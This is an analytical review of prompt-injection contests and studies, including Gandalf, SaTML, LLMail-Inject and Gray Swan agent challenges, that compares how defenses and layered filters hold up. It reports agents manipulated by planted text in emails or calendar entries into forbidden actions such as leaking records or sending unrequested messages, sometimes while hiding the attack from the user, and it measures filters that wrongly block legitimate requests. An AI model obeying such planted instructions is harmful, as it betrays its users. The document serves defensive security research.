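The fractions of attackers that get past each layer can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. People often use this multiplication to argue for stacking layers. For example, if one layer lets through half of all attackers and another lets through a fifth, the two together should let through a tenth.

The failure rates for GPT-3.5 in the general application were 0.52 at C1, 0.15 at C2 and 0.82 at C3. The shares that got through were therefore 0.48, 0.85 and 0.18, and independence predicts that

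0.48 × 0.85 × 0.18 = 0.073

or about 7% of sessions would pass all three. At level D, which combines the three defenses, 19% of sessions succeeded. At first sight, the stack was much weaker than multiplication predicts.

However, everyone who played D had already beaten C1, C2 and C3, so they were the most skilled and persistent players and had just practiced against each part of the defense. The prediction covers everyone who starts the C levels, so dropouts have to be counted too. If 7% of those starters beat all three C levels and 19% of that group beat D, only 1.4% of the starters beat D, which makes the stack about five times as strict as multiplication predicts. This count treats every dropout as a failure. That is reasonable for people who couldn't get past the long prompt, since they would be very unlikely to beat it with two filters added, but some dropouts were probably just bored.

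The same data can thus make the stack look weaker or stronger than independent layers. The 7% is unreliable because a player who is good at one level is probably good at the others. Beating three defenses one after another is also easier than getting a single message past all of them, since a player may beat the text check with one method and the long prompt with another that the text check would have blocked. Testing independence among players would have required sending some of them straight from B to D.

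Attacks per exploit doesn't show whether the layers' effects add or multiply either, because it counts only players who succeeded. The three C levels took 4.9, 1.0 and 6.6 times as many attempts as B. Multiplying these factors gives about 140 attempts for D, while adding the extra attempts gives about 45, close to the observed 42.1. But few players of a free game will send 140 messages to one level, so the average among winners could have stayed far below 140 even if the effects had multiplied perfectly.

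### How many players beat level D

Pfister and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of level D's players who beat it. Their text reports 2.9% in the general application, 6.3% in summarization and 6.4% in the wizard application. But their failure rates for the general application imply 19% with GPT-3.5, 22% with GPT-4 and 0% with GPT-4o-mini. Both the early preprint and the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025 contain this conflict.

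The shares of all players who solved each stage suggest an explanation.

| Application | Solved A | Solved C | Solved D | D divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 89.3% | 24.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Summarization | 87.8% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Topic | 85.6% | 15.7% | 1.0% | 6.4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and matches the percentages in the text. Those percentages would be right if everyone in the C column had gone on to play D, but the column is too large for that. In the general application, at most 18% of sessions against the long prompt succeeded with any model, so at most 18% of players can have beaten all three C levels. The 24.4% presumably includes people who beat only some of them.

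The failure rates near 0.8 are therefore the better estimate for people who actually played D, and the 2.9% probably comes from dividing by the wrong group. If roughly a fifth of D's players won and the winners were 0.7% of all players, only about 4% of players in the general application reached D. This explanation rests on rounded percentages, but Pfister and colleagues released their analysis scripts and the log, so a direct count could test it.

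The small shares also mean that level D had very few winners. Given the odds of landing in each application, 0.7% of the general players is something like 20 to 35 people, spread over three models. Summarization had perhaps 20 to 30 winners and the wizard application 50 to 60. Several entries in the tables above need care for this reason:

- GPT-4o-mini at level D in the general application had no winners. If only 30 people tried, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.
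- GPT-4o-mini at level D in summarization has 2.0 attacks per exploit, which would make the hardest level nearly as quick as the tutorial. One or a few lucky players probably produced this figure.
- GPT-4 at C3 in summarization has 139.0 attacks per exploit, but only about 1% of its sessions succeeded.
- GPT-4 at level D in the wizard application has 14.7, which is lower than the 19.1 at C3, although D contains the whole defense of C3.

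Pfister and colleagues left level D out of their analysis of attack types because they had too little data. Even the 42.1 for GPT-3.5 is based on a few dozen winners at most. It is good evidence that the stack was harder to beat than the checker alone, but it is not precise enough for planning.

### Which attacks each defense caught

Pfister and colleagues also tested the overlap between defenses more directly, by sending the same attacks to all of them. They took the last prompt of every session on the C levels, except in summarization, where refusals are hard to recognize. After removing duplicates, they sent each prompt to B, C1, C2 and C3 with its original model and application, and discarded the prompts that B blocked.

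Of the remaining attacks, 87% were blocked by at least one of the three defenses, but only 14.5% were blocked by all three. Most were therefore caught by just one or two. Pfister and colleagues conclude that the defenses catch different attacks and are worth combining.

These figures allow a rough check of whether the defenses blocked single messages independently. If 13% of attacks got past three independent defenses, at most 12% would have been blocked by all three. (The maximum occurs when each defense lets through 51% and blocks 49%, since 0.51³ is about 0.13 and 0.49³ is about 0.12.) The observed share was 14.5%, so the defenses overlapped somewhat more than independent ones would.

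The overlap among fresh attacks is probably larger than 14.5%, because the selection of prompts lowered that figure in two ways. Many of the prompts had just won a session, so they had already beaten one of the three defenses and were rarely blocked by all three. Discarding the prompts that B blocked also removed the attacks that every defense was most likely to catch.

The 13% that got through also overstates the number of breaks. Pfister and colleagues looked for the wording of a refusal, so a vague reply that kept the password safe would count as getting through.

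### What stacking costs legitimate users

The trial is part of a framework that Pfister and colleagues call D-SEC, the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model. The framework includes a developer who defends an application, attackers who try to exploit it, and ordinary users. Attackers and users interact with the application in sessions, where each reply can influence the next message. A test that runs a fixed list of attacks leaves out both this feedback and the ordinary users.

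D-SEC scores a defense by

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Q measures security, here as the attacker failure rate. R measures usefulness, here as the session completion rate, the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. The developer sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much usefulness matters. Blocking everything is the best defense at λ = 0, and blocking nothing is best at λ = 1. The formula treats all breaks as equally serious, although a developer could weight them by harm.

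Gandalf has no ordinary users, because everyone there is trying to get the password. Pfister and colleagues therefore tested the defenses on 1,000 ordinary requests from a public collection of chats and 60 borderline requests they wrote themselves. The borderline requests are legitimate but resemble attacks, such as a student's question about how a cipher works. The next table shows the percentage of requests that each level of the general application wrongly blocked.

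| Requests and model | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-3.5 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary, GPT-4 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Borderline, GPT-3.5 | 6.0 | 28.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Borderline, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 23.7 | 1.7 | 11.9 | 32.2 |
| Borderline, GPT-4 | 1.8 | 26.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 26.3 |

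With GPT-3.5, the full stack blocked 11% of ordinary requests and 42% of borderline ones. The 42% is a rough estimate because there were so few borderline requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 57%.

With GPT-4, the text check alone blocked 26.3% of borderline requests, the same share as all the layers together, while the long prompt alone blocked 3.5%. The long prompt also stopped 93% of the players who faced it in the general application, compared with 43% for the text check. A developer with these results might keep the long prompt and drop the word list, or limit the text check to replies that contain the password.

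Pfister and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by trying every rule for combining the three defenses. Blocking a message when any defense flagged it stopped 87% of the attacks in the overlap experiment but also 38% of the borderline requests. Blocking only when all three flagged it let through 99% of the borderline requests but stopped just 15% of the attacks. When security and usefulness counted equally, the best rule ignored a flag from the text check unless another defense also flagged the message. It scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for blocking on any flag. The gain is small, and it would matter less to a developer whose users rarely send borderline requests.

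The long prompt made the model's replies to harmless requests noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the model refused nothing. Counting false positives misses this effect, but users may find the product worse even if they are never blocked.

### Ending a session after three flags

None of the six levels penalized failed attempts. Pfister and colleagues used the log to estimate what would happen if the application closed a session after a set number of flagged messages.

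The researchers selected successful sessions whose final prompt none of the three C defenses blocked. They then ran every prompt from these sessions through all three defenses and counted the flags. In 75% of the sessions, the combined defense flagged at least three earlier prompts, so ending each session at the third flagged prompt would have stopped these players before they won.

This is the most encouraging result of the trial, though 75% is probably too high for attackers who know about the limit. Most of these players had faced only one of the three defenses and had no reason to avoid triggering the other two. Someone attacking the long prompt, for instance, could use words the text check would have flagged. An attacker who expects a limit can also practice elsewhere, send fewer careless messages or open a new account.

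The limit's cost depends heavily on who the legitimate users are. Pfister and colleagues estimate it by assuming that each message has the same independent chance of a false flag. For a conversation of ten messages with GPT-4 behind the full stack, the false positive rates above give these results:

| Type of messages | Chance of a false flag per message | Chance that a limit of three closes the session |
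|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.9% | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Borderline | 26.3% | about 1 in 2 |

In a January 2025 post about the trial, Lakera, which sells defenses of this kind, says a limit of four flags greatly improves security without much harm to usability. That is plausible for a general chatbot that gets mostly ordinary requests. At an IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords, the same limit could lock out a large share of users. False flags there would also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, so the assumption that flags are independent would fail. A developer can run the same calculation on a sample of real conversations before turning on a limit.

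## How individual defenses held up in open contests

Lakera designed every defense in the Gandalf trial. Open contests have tested a much wider range, including defenses that participants wrote and commercial filters. However, these contests mostly let attackers choose their own targets, so it is harder to tell how much of a result is due to the defense.

### Early contests with written instructions

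The HackAPrompt organizers wrote all ten challenges. Each was a prompt for an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, with a gap where participants could insert any text. The defenses were instructions and simple rules, such as a ban on certain letters. Schulhoff and colleagues collected about 600,000 prompts from roughly 2,800 people.

In *Tensor Trust*, each player guards an imaginary bank account with an access code and written instructions, which the game places before and after the visitor's text. An attack succeeds if the model replies only "access granted". *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed the game's record from June 2023 to February 2024 and found that 7.9% of 415,644 attacks on other players succeeded.

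Owners could rewrite a broken defense, so this record also contains evidence on whether replacing a defense helps. Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical attack texts into families and followed 12,531 cases in which a family broke an account for the first time. The owner came back within a week in only 27% of cases. In 78% of those, the owner had changed the defense by the end of the week, and in 32% within an hour.

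After owners changed a defense that had been broken, attacks from the same family succeeded against it 22% of the time, down from 52% before the change. Against other players' defenses, the same families kept succeeding about a quarter of the time. The exact text that had caused the break still worked in 36% of attempts, down from 86%, so many owners had not fixed the weakness it exploited. These rates come from partly different sets of cases, but in the 203 cases that allow a direct comparison, success also fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the changed defense than against other players' defenses.

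### How quickly the SaTML defenses fell

In the defense phase of the 2024 SaTML contest, teams protected a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, an open model from Meta. They could add three layers of at most 512 characters each: further instructions in the system prompt, a Python filter, and a filter that passed the reply to a language model with instructions. Both filters acted on the model's reply but could also use the user's message. Teams submitted 72 defenses, and the organizers accepted 44 after checking that the models could still answer ordinary questions.

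In the attack phase, teams could practice before they attacked for points, and they had ten guesses per defense. Each defense started with a value of 1, which the organizers multiplied by 0.85 each time another team broke it. This value scaled the attackers' points, so teams earned more for breaking a defense that few others had broken. The defense with the highest final value won.

Debenedetti and colleagues recorded 137,063 chats from 65 attacking teams. Thirty-five of the teams broke at least one defense, and together they broke every defense. The chat log has no timestamps, but the organizers described the pace in their announcement of the results, *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024). The team WreckTheLine prepared during practice. Counting from the start of scored attacks, it broke more than 30 defenses on the first day and all 42 defenses other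 than its own within a week.

A defense's final value shows how many teams broke it. Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, who took part in the contest, list the values of the leading defenses and their own in *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (2024). A value of 0.44, for instance, is about 0.85 to the fifth power, so five teams broke that defense.

| Defending team | Teams that broke its Llama-2 defense | Teams that broke its GPT-3.5 defense |
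|---|---|---|
| Hestia (first place) | 1 | 2 |
| RSLLM (second) | 5 | 9 |
| WreckTheLine (third) | 6 | 8 |
| Khomsky and colleagues (ninth) | 8 | 10 |

About 14 teams broke the average defense, counting breaks during practice. Far fewer broke Hestia's two defenses, though these too lasted less than a week. WreckTheLine broke both, so at most one other team can have broken either.

### What the surviving defenses had in common

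All three winning teams put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys. An attacker who extracted a decoy could waste one of the ten guesses on it. Decoys would delay attackers less in a system that allows unlimited guesses, and even in the contest, attackers learned to recognize them because they never changed.

The winners also relied more on program code than on a model to check replies. Hestia's code looked for the secret, the decoys and close variants of either. It also put the whole reply in capitals, which removed information about the secret because the secret was case-sensitive. Hestia used its model-based filter only to restore normal capitalization, RSLLM relied little on its own, and WreckTheLine had none. This fits GPT-3.5's poor results as a checker in Gandalf.

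The choice of model may have mattered as much as the filters. According to Hestia, six of the seven best defenses protected Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following the defender's instructions. Once an attacker got GPT-3.5 to reveal the secret, the model could also follow complicated instructions for disguising it. Llama-2 revealed the secret more easily but usually disguised it only slightly, so a filter could catch it. Khomsky and colleagues likewise found that their most promising attack on GPT-3.5 hardly ever worked on Llama-2.

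Debenedetti and colleagues describe only the winners' methods in detail, so how much each feature contributed is unclear. Teams whose defenses were broken early may also have used decoys. All 44 defenses are public, so someone could count how often each feature occurs among the weak ones.

Some filters helped attackers by responding differently when a reply contained the true secret, which let an attacker confirm a suspected secret without using up a guess. Many teams also correctly expected other teams to write defenses like their own, so they could prepare attacks on defenses they had never seen. This suggests that a widely used defense will be broken sooner than an unusual one.

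Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. Figures from Debenedetti and colleagues imply that about 3% of chats with a single attacking message succeeded, compared with almost 10% of chats with four or more. Attackers may have continued the chats that were going well. Still, a filter that judges each message alone can miss an attack that builds up over several messages that each look harmless.

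### Email defenses, alone and stacked

In the contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject*, participants planted instructions in an email to make an assistant send a message its user had not asked for. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defense failed to detect it, and the assistant sent exactly the right message to the right address.

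Participants knew how each defense worked and learned which steps of their attacks had succeeded, though they never saw the assistant's reply. Failed attempts carried no penalty. These conditions favored the attackers more than most real products would.

The first phase ran from December 9, 2024 to February 3, 2025, and 292 teams made 370,724 attempts. It tested four defenses separately and then all of them together, on GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's smaller open model Phi-3.

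| Defense | How it works | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Ordinary emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text of emails and tells the model to ignore instructions in it | 53% | – | – |
| Prompt Shield | Microsoft's commercial text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker | Checks the model's internal activity for signs that the emails changed its task | 44% | 159 | 4% |
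| LLM judge | Asks a language model whether the emails contain an attack | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All together | An attack has to get past every defense | 17% | – | 10% |

The success rates are for GPT-4o-mini in the hardest setup, where the assistant also had to find a figure in another email and send it to the attacker. Each team counts once, however many attempts it made. The averages in the next column cover all setups and exclude teams that never succeeded. They are also skewed. For Prompt Shield, the standard deviation is 426, almost five times the average, so a few teams with very long series of attempts must have pulled the average up.

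The judge was the best single layer on both measures, but it blocked more ordinary email. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the last column on 1,000 real work emails from the energy company Enron. Prompt Shield blocked none of them, so a stricter setting might have caught more attacks and reduced the judge's lead. The full stack blocked one email in ten, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for a real product without further tuning.

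If the four layers had failed independently, about 4% of teams would have got past the full stack (0.53 × 0.60 × 0.44 × 0.32), but 17% did. As in Gandalf, a team that can beat one layer is probably good at beating the others, and weaker teams may never have tried the full stack. The rates also seem to come from small numbers of teams. For instance, 52.9% would fit 9 successes among 17.

The log contains another sign that layers work well together. About 19% of the attempts that a defense detected also made the assistant try to send an email, compared with only 4% of undetected attempts. Disguising an instruction well enough to fool a detector may also make it too vague for the assistant to act on. Part of the difference arises because some undetected messages were harmless tests of the defense rather than attacks.

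Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the defenses on every first-phase attack that had made the assistant try to send an email. The judge caught 99.4% of them, although about a third of teams had beaten it in the hardest setup. Most of these attacks targeted other defenses, so the 99.4% is weak evidence of how well the judge would stop someone who keeps trying to beat it.

### Five weeks without a break

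The second phase ran from March 13 to April 17, 2025, with 110 new teams and 90,916 attempts. The organizers had strengthened almost all the defenses. They updated the classifier, ran TaskTracker on newer models, and rewrote the judge's instructions using attacks that had bypassed it. They also added protective instructions to every system prompt and blocked sentences that resembled earlier successful attacks.

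A leaderboard from this phase lists the number of teams that beat each defense in the simplest setup:

| Defense | Phi-3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 23 | 6 |
| TaskTracker, three versions | 13 to 19 | 3 to 5 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 3 |
| All together | 3 | 0 |

Nobody broke the full stack on GPT-4o-mini in either setup, the best result for layered defenses in any of these contests. Weaker attacks don't seem to explain this, because when Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the original classifier on attacks from both phases, it caught 60% from the first and only 42% from the second.

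It is still hard to estimate from this result how long the defense would remain useful. The leaderboard doesn't give the number of teams that tried each defense, and few can have been skilled enough to test the full stack, since only six beat the classifier alone. If 20 capable teams attacked the full stack and all failed, their true success rate could still be about 14%. Abdelnabi and colleagues also changed so many things at once that they cannot say which change helped. The three breaks on Phi-3 suggest that the model contributed a good deal.

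### One obstacle or several

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studies a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. In most of its 11 challenges, participants had to get a chatbot to reveal hidden data. The final challenge took several steps because participants had to get around an assistant's rules about who may read private performance reviews.

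Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. Of those 217, 98% solved the introductory challenge, 61% to 84% solved each of the next nine, and 34% solved the last one. These rates make the early defenses look weaker than they were, because they leave out anyone who tried and solved nothing.

The 34% has a different problem, because the 217 people it covers include 47 who never started the final challenge. Of the 170 who did, 74 solved it, so 56% failed. Experienced attackers did much better. Of those who started the final, 59% of the people with at least ten solves in total succeeded, compared with 1 of the 46 others. The final counted towards the ten, which slightly exaggerates the difference.

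There was only one multi-step challenge, and it came last, when people may have been tired or short of time. A single difficult obstacle might have stopped as many of them, so the result is weak evidence that several obstacles are much better than one.

The contest also shows how much solve times depend on when timing starts. The median participant solved a first challenge 13.6 hours after the contest began, but most of that time passed before they started. Measured from when they opened a challenge, the median was only 19 minutes.

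### The same task with and without a defense

Nasr and colleagues included a human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by planting text in material an AI agent would read, such as messages or calendar entries. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defense.

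For each of five defenses, Nasr and colleagues chose one task for the agent and one goal for the attacker. They then set up two challenges per model, one with the defense and one without. Comparing the two should show what the defense adds.

The contest included Spotlighting and four other defenses. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on that task. PromptGuard and the Protect AI detector are small classifiers that look for planted instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions, planted text probably caused them.

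The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first without the defense and then with it. The models are now out of date.

| Model | MELON | PromptGuard | Prompt Sandwiching | Spotlighting | Protect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 11.1 → 0.4 | – | – | – | 5.1 → 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 → 0.0 | – | – | – | 3.3 → 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 5.0 → 2.1 | 4.7 → 7.8 | 5.3 → 12.0 | 10.7 → 21.4 | 12.8 → 32.5 |
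| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7 → 0.3 | 9.3 → 23.8 | 4.4 → 3.0 | 28.8 → 43.7 | 2.9 → 4.8 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 2.3 → 1.1 | – | – | – | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 1.9 → 2.4 | – | – | – | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | – | 1.4 → 1.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.9 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | – | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.4 | – |
| Grok 4 | – | 1.5 → 8.9 | 14.3 → 7.8 | 10.9 → 2.7 | – |
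| Command A Reasoning | – | 5.4 → 12.0 | 4.3 → 6.5 | 20.5 → 32.8 | – |

(In the paper, the Protect AI entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro has only the label "gemini-2.5".)

The attackers' success rate rose in 17 of the 30 pairs of model and defense, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 3. MELON was the only defense that lowered the rate for most models. Adding PromptGuard to Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have more than doubled the rate.

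PromptGuard only removes suspicious material before the model acts on it, so it cannot have made the same attacks work better. The same is true of the Protect AI detector, whose rates rose for all four Gemini variants. The attempts must have been different. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change what the model reads, so they could in principle backfire, but these figures are poor evidence that they do.

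### Why the paired rates don't measure delay

As in HackAPrompt, participants had reason to keep shortening an attack after it had worked. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that models process). The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Every shortened version that worked raised the success rate.

Suppose an attacker fails 50 times against a defense, succeeds on the next attempt and then submits 30 shortened versions, 20 of which work. That makes 21 successes in 81 attempts, or 26%. Another attacker targets the undefended model, succeeds on the fifth attempt and stops, for a rate of 20%. Judged by these rates, the defense appears to have made the model easier to attack, even though the first success took about ten times as many attempts.

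Not every attacker tried every challenge, and Nasr and colleagues note that most attempts may have come from beginners or people sending the same text repeatedly. Since both challenges in a pair used the same tasks, an attacker could also develop a method on the undefended model and then use it on the defended one. Comparing survival curves for the two challenges therefore requires knowing which one each person tried first.

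Five entries in the table are 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge. A nonzero success rate rounds to 0.0% only if there were more than 2,000 attempts per success. That is possible but doubtful for MELON. Participants produced 69 successful attacks against it, and its six rates average about 1%, which suggests at most 6,600 attempts, or 1,100 per model. One success in 1,100 would appear as 0.1%.

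A difference in definitions is a more likely explanation. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task, while the paper's main results require only that the attacker's goal was met. An entry could therefore be exactly zero under the contest's definition even though someone had beaten the challenge under the looser one. The tables don't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell which explanation applies to each entry. Under either explanation, GPT-5's zeros aren't evidence that the Protect AI detector helped, because the rate was also 0.0% without it.

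### A crowd, an individual and a program

Nasr and colleagues also compared the participants with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. In the search, a language model proposes attacks, receives feedback on the results and revises the most promising attacks.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants as a group | 100% |
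| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 attempts each | 69% |

The group's perfect score depends on its size. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario and only one had to succeed, while the search was run once. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved the search's results considerably.

They also describe the group as more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 attempts. This count appears to exclude failed participants' attempts, so the group probably made many more in total.

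The individual comparison is fairer but includes only three people, because nobody else tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios, and the search beat the other two. Even in this comparison, people could spend more effort on some scenarios than on others.

The search is more useful than the contest for measuring delay because it stops at its first success and attacks every defense the same way. The next table shows its results on a larger set of tasks. The medians exclude tasks where the search never succeeded, and the second column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent could still complete. PIGuard is another small classifier, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

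| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median attempts | GPT-5 Mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5 Mini: median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
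| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching each raised the median number of attempts attackers needed by one. PIGuard more than tripled the median, but the agent could complete only about half as many ordinary tasks. Switching to GPT-5 Mini with no defense delayed attackers more than adding any of the defenses to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

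Even the longest median, 110 attempts, would cost an attacker with a script little time unless the product limited attempts.

### The argument over stacking filters

Nasr and colleagues argue that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. These filters are neural networks, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the filter and the model. Many of the successful attacks also looked like routine office messages. A filter strict enough to catch them would block a lot of legitimate material, and most of the filters they tested already interfered with ordinary work. They say their attacks also got through combinations of defenses, but the success rates they report are for single defenses.

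Debenedetti and colleagues are also pessimistic about filters after the SaTML contest, where defenders had the easy job of protecting one short, known string. They point out that an attacker can keep trying until something gets through, while the defender cannot constantly update the filter. In their contest, the defender could not update it at all. Results from Tensor Trust suggest that even changes made by amateurs to a defense make old attacks less reliable.

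LLMail-Inject provides the best evidence on how much combining defenses helps. In the first phase, combining all the defenses cut the share of successful teams to 17%, from 32% for the best single layer, but the share of ordinary emails blocked doubled from 5% to 10%. The lower success rate helps a developer who wants to slow attackers down, but it falls well short of the lasting protection that Nasr and colleagues have in mind.

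They concede that filters are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and call them a useful but limited part of a broader defense. A filter's value depends on who attacks the product. A shop guarding a discount code mostly faces casual visitors, who may leave after a few refusals, so a filter could serve it well until someone posts a way around it online.

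## Break rates during competitions against AI agents

Suppose the shop lets its assistant look up orders, email customers and issue refunds. The assistant is now an agent, and attackers break it by getting it to take a forbidden action, such as refunding the wrong account. Each tool gives attackers more actions to aim for, so organizers of contests against agents write dozens of scenarios, each with its own task, tools and forbidden action. They run these scenarios on many models, which gives participants hundreds of targets instead of one secret.

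These contests last for weeks, and organizers add new scenarios and models partway through. Participants can use what they learned on one target against the next, so the same model may face much better attackers in the third week than in the first.

Gray Swan's contests in 2025 and 2026 mainly tested the models' own training. For the second contest, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run in front of their models. A product that keeps its filters and limits repeated attempts should be harder to break than the models in these contests.

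### A month of attacks on 22 models

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 anonymized models in 44 scenarios, which the organizers released in four weekly waves. In some scenarios participants chatted with the agent, and in others they planted text in something it would read, such as a calendar entry. Their goals included obtaining another patient's medical records and getting a sales agent to charge more for insulin than the law allowed.

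The per-model results in Gray Swan (2025) add up to 62,137 breaks in about 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.5%. The rate ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Participants broke every model in every scenario.

Some breaks were not real failures. Automated judges made the initial decision about whether an attack had succeeded, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes participants who satisfied the wording of a goal without achieving it. One participant was supposed to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade, and got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. The organizers found such cases by reading a subset of the submissions, so the total number is unknown.

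The same paper also reports success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% overall. These can't be shares of all attempts, because the success rate across all attempts was 3.5%, which is lower than both the direct and indirect rates. The organizers may have counted only the attacks that participants submitted for judging. If the direct and indirect rates were calculated on the same basis, planted text worked almost five times as often as direct chat. Indirect attacks also succeeded more often in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the model's failure rates at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, although the two tests used different attacks.

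### Where "10 to 100 queries" comes from

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports in its abstract that nearly all agents violate their policies in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. This figure comes from replaying attacks that had already worked, so it doesn't measure the effort a person starting from nothing would need.

After the contest, the organizers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pair of model and scenario. That left 4,700 attacks, or about 107 per scenario, which they ran against 19 models. One attack was enough to break a model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten broke most models in nearly all scenarios.

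Participants had made about 41,000 attempts per scenario to produce that stock of attacks, and many of the attacks had already succeeded against the model being tested. A single query could contain a long conversation, because the organizers replayed a participant's earlier messages along with the last one. The figure of 10 to 100 queries therefore applies to an attacker who already has a library of proven attacks.

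During the contest, attackers averaged one break for every 15 attempts on the weakest model and one for every 68 on the strongest. These rates look similar to the replay result but measure something different. They include experts who reused a working attack many times, and they average over easy and hard scenarios, so a newcomer to a hard scenario might need far more attempts.

Results for strong attacks also show that one can't simply extrapolate from a single attempt to many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark beat that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The much lower observed rate at 100 attempts suggests that some targets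 resisted nearly every attempt.

### What counted as a break in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues published the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in March 2026. In this contest, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and achieved 8,648 breaks. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as email, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Four scenarios belonged to a trial round, so the results for individual models cover the other 37.

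Each scenario opened with a prepared conversation between a user and an agent. The attacker controlled one piece of text in it, such as a product review, and the agent then had one turn to respond. Attackers could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers rarely know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat the break rates they measured as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

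In most scenarios an attack also had to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. If an agent deleted a file and then told the user about the strange instruction, the attack did not count as a break.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The concealment rule widened that gap. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those cases also passed the check on the reply. For Opus, only 23.7% passed it, so a break rate of 0.5% implies that Opus took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A developer who cares about the action alone should therefore think of Gemini as about eight times as easy to attack as Opus. (This is approximate because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of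 the two checks.)

Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on computer-using agents and 2.5% on coding agents, but the rate was 16.2% when Gemini operated a computer. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored almost the same on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

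### How many scenarios fell

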